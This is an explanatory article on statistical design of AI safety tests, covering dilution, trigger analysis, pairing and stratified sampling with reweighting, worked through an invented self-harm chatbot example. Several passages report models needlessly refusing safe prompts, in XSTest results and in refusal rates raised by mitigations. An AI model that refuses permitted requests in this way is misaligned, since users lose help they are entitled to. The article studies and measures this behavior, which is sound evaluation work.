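# Designing AI safety test sets that exercise the behavior a mitigation targets

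## What a safety test score averages over

An AI safety test measures how often a model does something harmful. Testers send the model a set of prompts, which may be single requests or conversations up to the point where the model must reply, and count the responses that show a particular harmful behavior, called the target behavior. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run these tests before a release and after introducing a mitigation, which is a change to the model or its surrounding system meant to make the target behavior less frequent. A mitigation could be, for example, extra training or standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation.

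According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the company uses safety test results to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it, and what the next round of safety training should address. Anthropic's staff also write that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on a set of tests someone built.

Most requests to chatbots are harmless, so when a test set resembles everyday use, nearly all of its prompts are ones the mitigation cannot affect, and the average score barely changes. Using only dangerous prompts makes the change much larger, but the score then doesn't measure how often harm happens outside the test. A standard solution in survey statistics and auditing is to divide the population by risk, sample the risky groups more heavily, and weight the results by each group's true share of the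 population.

### One model, many failure rates

A failure rate is the share of a model's responses that show the target behavior on a stated set of prompts. It is defined only for that set, so the same model can have different failure rates on different sets.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, gives two figures for harassment. On conversations built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses broke the company's policy. On conversations resembling ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns did. The first rate is more than 300 times the second. The grading may have differed somewhat between the two tests, but the choice of prompts almost certainly accounts for most of the gap.

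The prompts also determine how large a mitigation's effect appears. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports tests on suicide and self-harm with and without the consumer app's standing instructions. On single requests, the instructions raised the share of harmless responses from 99.30% to 100%. On longer conversations, in which a simulated user gradually tried to steer the model toward harm, they raised the share handled appropriately throughout from 60% to 94%. An evaluator who tested only single requests would have concluded that the instructions have almost no effect. The figures for longer conversations have margins of error of 14 and 7 percentage points, but the two ranges do not overlap.

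After a model is released, users supply the prompts, and the mix of prompts changes over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked misbehavior in ChatGPT week by week. For many kinds of misbehavior, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when OpenAI introduced the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions in those months, so changing prompts are only part of the explanation. Still, a developer cannot assume that a difference between this month's rate and last month's was caused by a change in the model.

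### A chatbot with three kinds of conversation

Take an invented chatbot whose developer worries about one target behavior: replies that help or encourage users to harm themselves. The developer sorts conversations into three risk strata. A risk stratum is a group of prompts with similar expected risk, and the developer must define it before the tested model answers. (Sorting afterwards, by whether the model failed, would be circular. Every conversation in the "risky" group would be a failure, and each new model would get a different set of groups.)

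Ordinary conversations make up 98% of use. They consist of benign prompts, such as a request to convert a recipe to metric units, which have almost no chance of producing the target behavior with or without the mitigation. Another 1.9% are borderline conversations, such as one in which a user asks for help with a resignation letter and mentions feeling hopeless. The remaining 0.1% are high-risk conversations in which the user states an intention to self-harm and asks for help with it.

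The chatbot fails in 0.01% of ordinary conversations, 1% of borderline ones and 20% of high-risk ones. The developer then adds a mitigation that cuts the high-risk failure rate to 5% and changes nothing else.

| Stratum | Share of conversations | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Failures per million conversations, before | Failures per million conversations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
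| Ordinary | 98% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 98 | 98 |
| Borderline | 1.9% | 1% | 1% | 190 | 190 |
| High-risk | 0.1% | 20% | 5% | 200 | 50 |
| All | 100% | 0.0488% | 0.0338% | 488 | 338 |

The bottom row gives the prevalence, which is the failure rate over all real use of a system in a stated period. If 488 of last month's million conversations contained a failure, last month's prevalence was 0.0488%. To compute it, multiply each stratum's failure rate by its share of use and add up the products:

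Before: (0.98 × 0.01%) + (0.019 × 1%) + (0.001 × 20%) = 0.0098% + 0.0190% + 0.0200% = 0.0488%

After: (0.98 × 0.01%) + (0.019 × 1%) + (0.001 × 5%) = 0.0098% + 0.0190% + 0.0050% = 0.0338%

So the mitigation removes three quarters of the failures in the high-risk stratum and about 31% of failures overall. Only one conversation in a thousand is high-risk, but these conversations produce 41% of the failures before the mitigation. The other 59% come from conversations that a test made only of high-risk prompts would leave out.

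If the same chatbot were instead tested on equal numbers of prompts from each stratum, its failure rate would be about 7% before the mitigation and 2% after it. Both figures are correct, but they don't describe what users experience.

The mix of conversations can also change in real use. Suppose people hear that the chatbot is supportive in a crisis, and the high-risk share rises from 0.1% to 0.4% while the share of ordinary conversations falls by the same amount. Prevalence rises back to 0.0488%, even though the mitigation works exactly as well as before. Someone watching only prevalence would conclude that the mitigation had stopped working.

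### Does the mitigation work, and how much harm is there?

In the example, the fall from 20% to 5% shows how well the mitigation works where it is needed, while the rates of 0.0488% before the mitigation and 0.0338% after it show how much harm occurs in real use. Williams and colleagues make much the same distinction in describing the goals of pre-release testing. Testers want to know how a model behaves under stress in situations that hardly ever arise, as well as what misbehavior will occur after release and how often.

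The natural way to test whether a mitigation works is with a hard-case set, a test set of prompts chosen because they are likely to produce the target behavior. Transluce, a research organization, built a large one in 2026, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in mental health crises and 77 variants of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about how real people bring such problems to their chatbots, which made the simulated users more realistic. The set is still not representative, because every simulated user was in crisis and most real users are not. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that results from its difficult tests for teenage users "should not be interpreted as estimates" of how often the behaviors typically occur.

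Measuring harm in real use requires a representative sample, such as ten thousand conversations drawn at random from last month's logs, so that common requests dominate it. The choice of logs also affects what the sample represents. Williams and colleagues drew on ChatGPT conversations but left out business customers, temporary chats and anything with a file attached, among other traffic, and they say their estimates best describe the traffic that remained.

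*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a different statistical distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. It separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST advises evaluators to state which they mean because the uncertainty differs. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. For a hard-case set, however, the wider population also consists of hard cases, so generalizing to it gives a better estimate of the 20% but no estimate of the 0.0488%.

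Which answer a developer needs depends on the decision. An engineer choosing between two versions of the self-harm mitigation should look at the high-risk stratum, because the versions differ only there. So should an engineer checking that a new model has not lost a protection the old one had. OpenAI required a set of alignment tests before its own staff could use GPT-6 Astra, and tests of that kind check how a model behaves in difficult situations, even rare ones. Prevalence matters more for deciding how many human reviewers to hire, which harms to work on first, or what to tell a regulator about how common a problem is.

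Some decisions need both, usually because the mitigation has a drawback. The example mitigation prevents 150 failures per million conversations. If it also made the chatbot refuse one ordinary conversation in a thousand, it would cause 980 needless refusals per million. That might well be acceptable when the failures concern suicide, but nobody can judge the tradeoff without knowing how common each kind of conversation is.

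The standing instructions that helped Claude so much in long conversations about self-harm also slightly raised its refusals of acceptable single requests on the subject, from 0% to 0.45%. Anthropic calls those requests benign, meaning that the topic is sensitive but the model should answer. They are benign in a test for harmful replies but closer to hard cases in a test for needless refusals, so whether a prompt is benign depends on the target behavior.

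### Messages, conversations and users

A rate also needs a unit. Testers can measure the share of messages that show a failure, the share of conversations that contain at least one, or the share of users who encountered one in a given week.

A rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated over users or messages. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among about 0.07% of weekly users but in only 0.01% of messages. For example, suppose 10,000 users each send 50 messages in a week, for a total of 500,000. If seven of those users show such signs in about seven messages each, the rate is 0.07% of users and roughly 0.01% of messages.

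OpenAI's figures for suicide, 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. All four numbers measure how often the dangerous situation arises, which corresponds to the size of a stratum. The model's failure rate within that stratum is a separate measurement.

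The failure rate per conversation is usually higher than the rate per message, because a long conversation offers more chances to go wrong. If each reply failed independently with a probability of 1%, a conversation with 20 replies would contain at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Real failures are not independent but cluster in conversations that have already gone badly, which lowers the conversation rate toward the message rate.

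Without the standing instructions, Claude's failure rate on self-harm was 0.7% for single responses and 40% for longer conversations. By the same arithmetic, twenty independent replies at 0.7% each would produce a failure in only about 13% of conversations. Scoring whole conversations instead of single responses therefore probably explains only part of the difference, and the rest comes from harder prompts and a different grading standard.

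A score can also average over individual claims instead of whole responses. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to the newer model making more claims per response. The 3% figure is more relevant to a reader who cares whether a whole answer can be trusted.

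In the invented chatbot example, the unit is the conversation, and a conversation fails if any reply shows the target behavior. This rule is stricter than the common practice of judging only the last reply. OpenAI grades the last reply in its standard tests and every reply in its tests with simulated users.

A grader has to decide whether a response shows the target behavior. The grader may be a person, such as a psychiatrist reading transcripts, or another model. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to label the last reply in each conversation. The score also depends on how strict the grader is. Anthropic deliberately grades responses to single harmful requests strictly, and many of the responses it marked as failures in the illegal-drugs category actively discouraged drug use but included some procedural detail. Experts do not always agree either. OpenAI found that clinicians judging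 ChatGPT's replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time.

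## How harmless prompts shrink the measured effect of a mitigation

In the invented chatbot, the mitigation lowers the high-risk failure rate by 15 percentage points but prevalence by only 0.015 points, a thousand times less. Statisticians call this effect dilution, and it occurs whenever an average includes cases that the change cannot affect. The mitigation works just as well on high-risk prompts, but small differences are hard to tell from chance, so a heavily diluted test can make an excellent mitigation look useless.

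### The dilution formula

The trigger rate is the share of all prompts on which the mitigation could change the outcome. Call it q. In the example only high-risk conversations qualify, so q is 0.1%. As in the earlier prevalence calculation, the overall failure rate is a weighted average, here of two groups:

Overall rate = q × (rate on triggered prompts) + (1 − q) × (rate on the rest)

Subtracting the "before" version of this equation from the "after" version gives the dilution formula:

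Overall effect = q × (effect on triggered prompts) + (1 − q) × (effect on the rest)

For the chatbot, that is (0.001 × −15 points) + (0.999 × 0 points) = −0.015 points.

Analysts usually drop the second term because they assume the change does nothing outside the triggered cases. The average effect is then the share of cases that are triggered multiplied by the effect in those cases. Schultzberg and Ankargren's *Reduce Dilution and Improve Sensitivity with Trigger Analysis* gives an example from their work on experiments at Spotify. If 10% of users see a change and it moves their behavior by 2 units, the average over all users moves by 0.2.

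Dropping the second term is risky, however, because its multiplier, 1 − q, is nearly 1 and so barely shrinks it. Suppose the self-harm mitigation also raised the failure rate in ordinary conversations from 0.01% to 0.03%. That would add 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 percentage points to prevalence, more than the 0.015 points the mitigation saves. The chatbot would do slightly more harm than before, while a high-risk test would still show a 75% improvement.

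The trigger rate also depends on the prompts. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters, mainly for cybersecurity and biology, that pass flagged requests to an older model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early data, in which fewer than 5% of sessions involved a handover. Outside testers saw higher rates, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis, which runs a composite of ten tests, recorded a handover on about 8% of tasks, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The same filter would therefore have little effect on Artificial Analysis's average score but a large effect on an average over Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions.

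### How many prompts a test needs

Before running a test, an evaluator can calculate how many prompts it needs. Two conventions are common. A significance level of 5% means that if the mitigation does nothing, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an effect. A power of 80% means that if the mitigation has the effect the evaluator expects, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. When each model answers its own random set of prompts, the number needed per model is approximately

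n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the mitigation. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. Miller (2024) derives a more general version for tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

In the high-risk stratum, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.15², or about 73 prompts. On unselected traffic it is 7.85 × (0.000488 + 0.000338) ÷ 0.00015², or about 288,000.

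| Prompts drawn from | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Difference (points) | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk conversations | 20% | 5% | 15 | 73 |
| High-risk and borderline, in their natural proportions | 1.95% | 1.2% | 0.75 | 4,300 |
| All conversations | 0.0488% | 0.0338% | 0.015 | 288,000 |

With 73 high-risk prompts per model, the evaluator should expect about 15 failures before the mitigation and 4 after. Those counts are small for a formula based on the normal distribution, and a stricter version requires nearly 90 prompts. With 288,000 random conversations per model, the expected counts are about 141 and 97.

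Most of the gap between 73 and 288,000 is simple scarcity, since an evaluator has to draw a thousand random conversations to find one that is high-risk. But 288,000 conversations contain about 288 high-risk ones, which is still four times as many as the small test needs. Most of the excess is there to overcome noise from ordinary and borderline failures. The mitigation doesn't touch them, but their number varies by chance from sample to sample. If they never occurred, about 87,000 conversations would be enough. (A grader that wrongly marks harmless replies as failures makes this noise worse.)

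Few safety tests use 288,000 prompts. With 10,000 random conversations per model, the evaluator should expect about five failures before the mitigation and three after, and would have roughly an 8% chance of detecting the improvement. About one time in four, the model would fail more often with the mitigation than without it. Miller suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions, but that figure is for detecting a difference of three percentage points. On 1,000 random conversations, each version of the chatbot would more likely than not show no failures.

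In the middle row of the table, the developer is unsure which conversations the mitigation affects and includes the borderline ones. The trigger rate rises to 2% and the effect on triggered prompts falls to 0.75 points, but their product is still 0.015. A stratum that is too wide therefore gives the right answer but needs more prompts. Adding prompts can't recover the real effects that a too-narrow stratum leaves out, so the wider stratum is the safer choice if the developer can run 4,300 prompts.

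A stratum must also contain prompts that the old model fails. If the old model passes nearly every prompt, the test is saturated and can show little improvement.

### What online experiments found

Companies that run websites dealt with dilution well before chatbots were common. They test changes with A/B tests, in which a computer randomly assigns each user to the old or the new version of the site. Many changes affect only a few users, which dilutes the measured effect. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) describes the problem at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where a better weather result matters only to someone who searches for the weather. Some features appeared in less than 0.1% of traffic. For any feature that reached less than 20% of traffic, Microsoft required a trigger analysis, which compares the two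 versions only on the cases that the feature could affect.

DoorDash, a delivery company, tested a fraud check similar to a safety mitigation, which asked suspicious customers to verify their credit cards. According to *ab testing trigger counterfactual logging*, the company found no significant effect among all 44.5 million users in the experiment, but fraud fell significantly among the 292,000 (about 0.7%) who needed verification.

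*Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021), written at Airbnb, gives a rule of thumb for the gain from analyzing only triggered users and then multiplying the result by the trigger rate, q. This reduces the variance of the estimated overall effect to about q times its original value, so at a trigger rate of 5% the variance falls roughly 20-fold. An average over all N users has a variance of s²/N, where s² is the variance of a single user's result. An average over only the qN triggered users has a larger variance, s²/(qN), but multiplying that average by q multiplies its variance by q², which leaves q × s²/N.

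Bing's experiments fit the rule fairly well. Deng and Hu used a related method that measures background noise from the untriggered sessions and subtracts it. The method left 1.75% of the original variance when a feature appeared in 1.3% of sessions, and 46% when a feature appeared in 60% of sessions.

The rule does not carry over to rare failures because it works only if triggered and untriggered cases are about equally noisy. In the chatbot example, high-risk conversations are much noisier, because whether one fails is quite uncertain, while ordinary conversations almost never fail. Analyzing only the 288 high-risk conversations among 288,000 random ones would therefore cut the variance about fourfold rather than a thousandfold. A safety tester saves much more by not running the other 287,712 conversations. Website experimenters rarely have that option, since they cannot choose who visits.

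Later work treated triggering as a matter of degree rather than yes or no. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (Das, Lee and Sinha, 2024) considers a retailer that compares two models for ordering the photographs on product pages. A visit to a page is a trigger if the two models would order the photographs differently. A product's trigger intensity is the share of its visits that are triggers. Checking every visit would have cost tens of millions of dollars, so the retailer checked between 10 and 70 visits per product and estimated the rest.

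Over five months and 92 tested changes, this reduced the average standard error by 36% and raised the number of statistically significant results from 21 to 31. Sampling introduces errors in the estimated intensities, which pull the estimated effect slightly toward zero. That bias shrinks as the retailer checks more visits, and Das and colleagues could not detect it in their data. The old and new methods agreed on whether a change helped or hurt in only 70 of the 92 tests, which suggests that many of the effects were too small for either method to measure reliably.

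An AI developer without a clear list of risky prompts could use the same idea. It could run the model with and without the mitigation on a few dozen conversations from each topic, then estimate how often the mitigation makes a real difference in that topic.

Dilution can also hide harm when a company introduces several changes at once. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) simulates experiments on 100,000 members in which each change triggers for 30% of them. If two changes trigger independently, only 9% of members encounter both. Evaluating each change separately missed a harmful interaction confined to that 9%, but estimating effects within each combination of triggers detected it. Chatbots often have several mitigations, such as a filter and a set of standing instructions, and the prompts that trigger both could be a tiny share of traffic.

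### Conversations of unequal length

Multiplying the trigger rate by the triggered effect is exact for totals and for rates in which every case counts once. The chatbot failure rate is one such rate, because each conversation either fails or doesn't. The product can be badly wrong when each unit's score is itself an average.

Deng and Hu show this with two search users and a feature that saves time. User 1 has two sessions, and the feature saves 100 milliseconds in one of them, for an average of 50 milliseconds per session. User 2 has ten sessions, and the feature saves 20 milliseconds in one of them, for an average of 2 milliseconds per session. The true effect per user is the average of 50 and 2, or 26 milliseconds saved.

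The simple formula gives a different answer, 18 milliseconds. The average saving in triggered sessions is (100 + 20) ÷ 2 = 60 milliseconds, the average trigger rate is (1/2 + 1/10) ÷ 2 = 0.3, and 60 × 0.3 = 18.

The formula fails because it averages the effects and the trigger rates separately, even though the feature helped most for the user who triggered it most often. Multiplying each user's effect by that user's trigger rate before averaging fixes this and gives (100 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 26. Deng and Hu sometimes found that the simple formula's estimate fell outside the 95% confidence interval they got by analyzing all the data directly.

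Suppose an evaluator scores each conversation by the share of its replies that fail, then averages over conversations. In a short conversation, one of five replies answers a high-risk message, and the mitigation makes that reply 10 points less likely to fail, so the conversation's score improves by 2 points. In a long conversation, one of 20 replies answers a high-risk message, and the mitigation makes that reply 60 points less likely to fail, so the score improves by 3 points. The true average improvement is 2.5 points, but the simple formula multiplies the average effect on high-risk replies (35 points) by their average share of a conversation (0.125) and gives about 4.4.

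The formula overstates the effect here because the mitigation has the largest effect in conversations where high-risk messages make up the smallest share. That pattern is plausible for mitigations that matter mainly in long conversations. Pooling all 25 replies and counting failures avoids the error, but it measures the improvement per reply, which is 2.8 points and gives long conversations more weight.

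The evaluator must also decide how much of a conversation to treat as triggered. Deng and Hu distinguish between analyzing only the sessions in which a feature appeared and analyzing everything a user did after first encountering it. The first approach is more precise but misses delayed effects. In a chatbot, one changed reply can alter everything the user writes next, so it is safer to keep all messages from the first high-risk one onward.

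### Sorting by the prompt and not by the answer

Trigger analysis goes wrong when the change under test affects which cases count as triggered. Schultzberg and Ankargren imagine an experiment on the footer of a web page in which the analyst includes only users who scroll to the bottom. If the new version also has a banner that urges people to scroll down, its group will include casual visitors who would otherwise have left, and the two groups will no longer be comparable.

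Subtler versions are common. For example, a new page that loads slightly more slowly loses impatient users before they reach the bottom. At Spotify, badly designed filters of this kind are the most frequent reason that two groups' sizes don't match the intended split. Microsoft compares this to judging aircraft survival only from the planes that returned, and requires every A/B test to pass a check on group sizes.

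The danger is greater in AI safety testing because a mitigation is meant to change the model's answers. Suppose an evaluator takes 1,000 high-risk conversations and studies only those that went on to discuss methods of self-harm. Before the mitigation, 250 conversations discussed methods, and 200 of them contained a failure, a rate of 80%. The mitigation teaches the model to steer away from the subject. Afterward, only 60 conversations discuss methods, and 50 of them contain a failure, a rate of 83%. The number of failures has fallen by three quarters, but the failure rate in the selected group has risen.

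The evaluator should therefore assign strata using only information that is the same whichever model answers, such as the user's opening message or a fixed conversation history that both models receive. Later messages in a live conversation are unsuitable because they partly depend on what the model said. If the user is simulated, the evaluator can sort conversations by a description of the user written in advance. For its longer tests, Anthropic has policy experts write such descriptions, which cover each simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics.

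The retailer's definition of a trigger uses the models' outputs, but it is legitimate because it compares both models' rankings. A visit counts if the rankings differ, regardless of which one the customer saw. This definition is harder to apply to language models because extra training changes the wording of almost every answer, so nearly every prompt would count as triggered. It works better for a filter like Fable 5's, where an evaluator can check whether the filter intervened and, if it didn't, treat the answer as unaffected.

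### Giving both models the same prompts

In an A/B test, each user normally sees one version, but an AI evaluator can give the same prompt to the model with and without the mitigation and compare the outcomes. This is called pairing, and Miller describes the resulting gain in precision as "free". Pairing works because some prompts are hard for both models. If the models answer separate sets, one may get more hard prompts by chance, which can't happen when they share a set.

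For pass-or-fail outcomes, only prompts on which the two models differ provide evidence about the effect. The number of prompts needed becomes

n = 7.85 × [(share of prompts on which the outcomes differ) − (difference in failure rates)²] ÷ (difference in failure rates)²

Suppose the chatbot's mitigation turns some failures into passes and changes no other outcomes. In the high-risk stratum, the two models' outcomes then differ on 15% of prompts, and the evaluator needs about 45 prompts instead of 73 per model. On unselected traffic, the requirement falls from 288,000 conversations to about 52,000. Those 52,000 include about 52 high-risk conversations, close to the 45 needed in the high-risk stratum, so pairing has removed nearly all the noise from unrelated failures. The evaluator still needs a large sample because only about 1 in 1,000 conversations is high-risk.

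Pairing helps only to the extent that both models fail on the same prompts. Real models' failures won't overlap quite so well, because their answers are partly random. The same model may fail on a borderline prompt in one run and pass it in the next. If the ordinary and borderline failures fall on different prompts in each run, the required sample size on unselected traffic rises back to about 253,000.

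Asking for several answers to each prompt and averaging the scores reduces this randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows this on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An evaluator comparing two typical models on separate problems could detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Pairing lowered this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowered it to between 2 and 4. Averaging cannot make up for having few prompts, because an evaluator who collects a hundred answers to one high-risk prompt still learns little about the others.

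Pairing gave a slightly larger gain on an existing leaderboard than in the chatbot's high-risk case. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between models and found that an unpaired test typically needed 2.15 times as many prompts as a paired one. Kotawala also warns that a common mistake, adjusting a standard sample-size calculator's output for pairing, can leave an evaluator with half the prompts required, because several calculators account for the variation in only one of the two models.

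A simple check on the whole procedure is to compare two samples of answers from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. If the procedure repeatedly shows significant differences between such samples, it will also show them between models that behave identically.

### Why benign prompts still belong in the test

Benign prompts dilute the result, so it is right to drop them when measuring how well the mitigation works on high-risk prompts. But without them, a developer has no evidence about the second term of the dilution formula, which is the effect on all other prompts. The example above shows that a tiny effect there can cancel the mitigation's benefit.

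Deng and Hu recommend testing that term directly with a trigger-complement analysis, which compares the old and new versions using only cases the change should not affect. They did this for three experiments at Bing and found no significant difference in any. They acknowledge that such a test can never prove there is no effect, but say they accept the simpler explanation when nothing contradicts it.

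That is reasonable with tens of millions of users but much less so with a typical set of benign prompts. Detecting a rise in ordinary failures from 0.01% to 0.03% would take about 78,000 prompts per model. With 2,000 prompts, the expected number of failures is below one at either rate, so finding no increase is almost no evidence that the rate stayed the same. An equivalence test is better, because the evaluator states in advance the largest acceptable increase and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. 2,000 prompts would be too few to rule it out, and the developer would have to rely on knowledge of how the mitigation works or collect more data.

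Benign prompts are far better at revealing needless refusals, a side effect often common enough to show up in a few hundred prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training a model to reject harmful requests more firmly can also make it reject harmless ones that look similar, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of whether models refuse safe prompts. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt and 14% without it. A model from the French company Mistral fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe requests. Adding a protective instruction reduced its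 unsafe replies but raised its full refusals of safe prompts to 9.6%. A test made only of unsafe prompts would have shown the drop in unsafe replies but not the rise in refusals of safe prompts.

These models are long out of date, but researchers still use XSTest. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests its models on 214 of the safe prompts and on 962 prompts from the later OR-Bench. The full OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that seem toxic, in ten categories. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) builds on OR-Bench to study small models for use in criminal law. It finds that telling a model it is working for a legal authority can make it refuse more often. A developer who added such an instruction to reduce refusals would discover the problem only by testing harmless requests.

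Newer tests also keep safe and unsafe prompts apart. *RefusalBench* (2026) measures how often 19 models refuse 141 biology research prompts. It also includes 15 prompts that a model should refuse, which it leaves out of the main results. Without them, a model that never refused anything would look ideal. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) studies ways to reduce needless refusals, so the roles are reversed, with safe prompts used to test whether the method works and unsafe prompts used to check whether it has weakened the model's protections.

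A few hundred harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest and OR-Bench, can show whether a mitigation causes needless refusals. But these prompts are especially likely to trigger such refusals, so estimating how many users the problem affects requires a random sample of ordinary requests.

The final report should give results for harmful and benign prompts separately, as Anthropic does in its tests of Claude Fable 5.1. On single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, the consumer app's standing instructions raised the share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, but also raised refusals of acceptable requests from 0% to 0.34%. An equally weighted average of the two error rates would fall from about 2.7% to 0.4%, hiding the increase in refusals.

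Separate figures let a reader weigh the two effects. The instructions prevent about 4.9 harmful responses per hundred harmful requests and cause about 0.34 needless refusals per hundred acceptable ones. If acceptable requests on these subjects outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to one, the instructions cause more needless refusals than they prevent harmful responses. This ratio is rough because Anthropic's test prompts are not a random sample of what users ask. Anthropic also ran these tests without the filters it uses in the released product, and its cybersecurity filters block some benign requests.

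## Sampling risky cases more heavily and weighting them back

A random sample of 10,000 conversations with the hypothetical chatbot contains too few failures to measure anything well, and a test made only of high-risk conversations cannot show how common failures are across all conversations. Survey statisticians had the same problem with human populations, and between 1934 and 1952 they worked out how to sample some groups more heavily than others and still get correct figures for the whole population.

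### Choosing at random within groups

Many early survey-takers tried to hand-pick a sample that resembled the whole population. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani did this in the 1920s, when they had to choose which part of the 1921 census to preserve. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages for several known characteristics, such as the birth rate, matched the national ones. They reported that the first estimates from this sample were unsatisfactory.

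In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) explained that such matching is reliable only if the quantity of interest rises or falls in a straight line with the matched characteristics. When he plotted income against birth rate for the Italian districts, the relationship was far from a straight line.

An evaluator who hand-picks prompts to match the topics in real traffic takes the same risk. Even if a tenth of the prompts concern health, as in the logs, the hand-picked health prompts may be easier or harder than the ones users send.

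Neyman proposed instead dividing the population into strata and choosing at random within each. The statistician A. L. Bowley had already studied stratified samples, but only ones in which each stratum had the same share of the sample as of the population. Neyman dropped that restriction, which allowed oversampling, or giving a stratum a larger share of the test than it has in real use.

### Why weighting removes the bias

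When the developer tests equal numbers of conversations from each stratum, the plain average of about 7.0% is roughly 140 times the true prevalence. The stratified estimator corrects this. It is the earlier prevalence calculation with sample rates in place of the true ones:

Estimated prevalence = sum over strata of (share of real use × failure rate in the sample)

This works because oversampling changes only the proportions of the strata. The developer still samples at random within each stratum, so the failure rate measured there is right on average, and weighting each rate by its stratum's true share restores the original proportions. Neyman showed that this holds for any strata, as long as the sample includes cases from each one.

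A more general version handles any set of unequal chances. Hansen and Hurwitz published it in 1943 for samples in which the same case can come up twice, and Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the version for samples without repeats. Each sampled case receives a sampling weight of one over its chance of selection:

Estimated total = sum over sampled cases of (outcome ÷ chance of selection)

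For a failure rate, the outcome is 1 if the response fails and 0 if it doesn't. The table applies the formula to a million conversations from last month. The sample sizes come from a rule derived below, and the failure counts are typical results.

| Stratum | Conversations | Sampled | Sampling weight | Failures found | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980,000 | 8,105 | 120.9 | 1 | 120.9 |
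| Borderline | 19,000 | 1,564 | 12.1 | 16 | 194.4 |
| High-risk | 1,000 | 331 | 3.0 | 66 | 199.4 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | | 83 | 514.7 |

The weighted estimate is 515 failures per million, or 0.0515%, and the true figure is 488 per million. Without weighting, the rate would be 83 out of 10,000, or 0.83%.

The weights remove the bias because they make every failure in the population count as one failure on average. For example, an ordinary conversation that fails has a 1 in 121 chance of entering the sample. It counts as 121 failures when sampled and as zero otherwise, so over many repeated samples it averages one.

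De Waal and Scholtus (2023) point out in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that weighting requires chances of selection that are known and greater than zero. Weights can't make up for conversations that could never have entered the sample, and a developer can't compute them without knowing the chances of selection. For example, conversations that users chose to report have no known chance of selection, so a developer can't weight them back to all traffic, however many there are.

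### Dividing 10,000 prompts among the strata

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one sample. The standard error measures how far off it typically is, and the variance is the square of the standard error. For the stratified estimator,

Variance = sum over strata of (share² × standard deviation² ÷ number of prompts)

The standard deviation measures how much outcomes vary within a stratum. For a pass-or-fail outcome with failure rate p, it is √(p(1 − p)). *Learning to Sample* (Walenz, Sintos and colleagues, 2019) gives the full formula, which subtracts a second term to account for samples that cover much of the population. In the chatbot example, that term lowers the standard error by less than 2%.

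To find the best division, consider one extra prompt. Adding it to a stratum lowers the variance by about share² × standard deviation² ÷ (number of prompts)². If that gain is larger in one stratum than in another, the developer should move a prompt from the second to the first. No move helps once the gain is equal everywhere, and this happens when

Number of prompts in a stratum is proportional to share × standard deviation

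This rule is called Neyman allocation. Neyman derived it by splitting the variance into three terms. Only one of them depends on how the sample is divided, and that term is zero when the division follows the rule.

| Stratum | Share | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.0100 | 0.00980 | 8,105 |
| Borderline | 0.019 | 0.0995 | 0.00189 | 1,564 |
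| High-risk | 0.001 | 0.4000 | 0.00040 | 331 |
| All | 1 | | 0.01209 | 10,000 |

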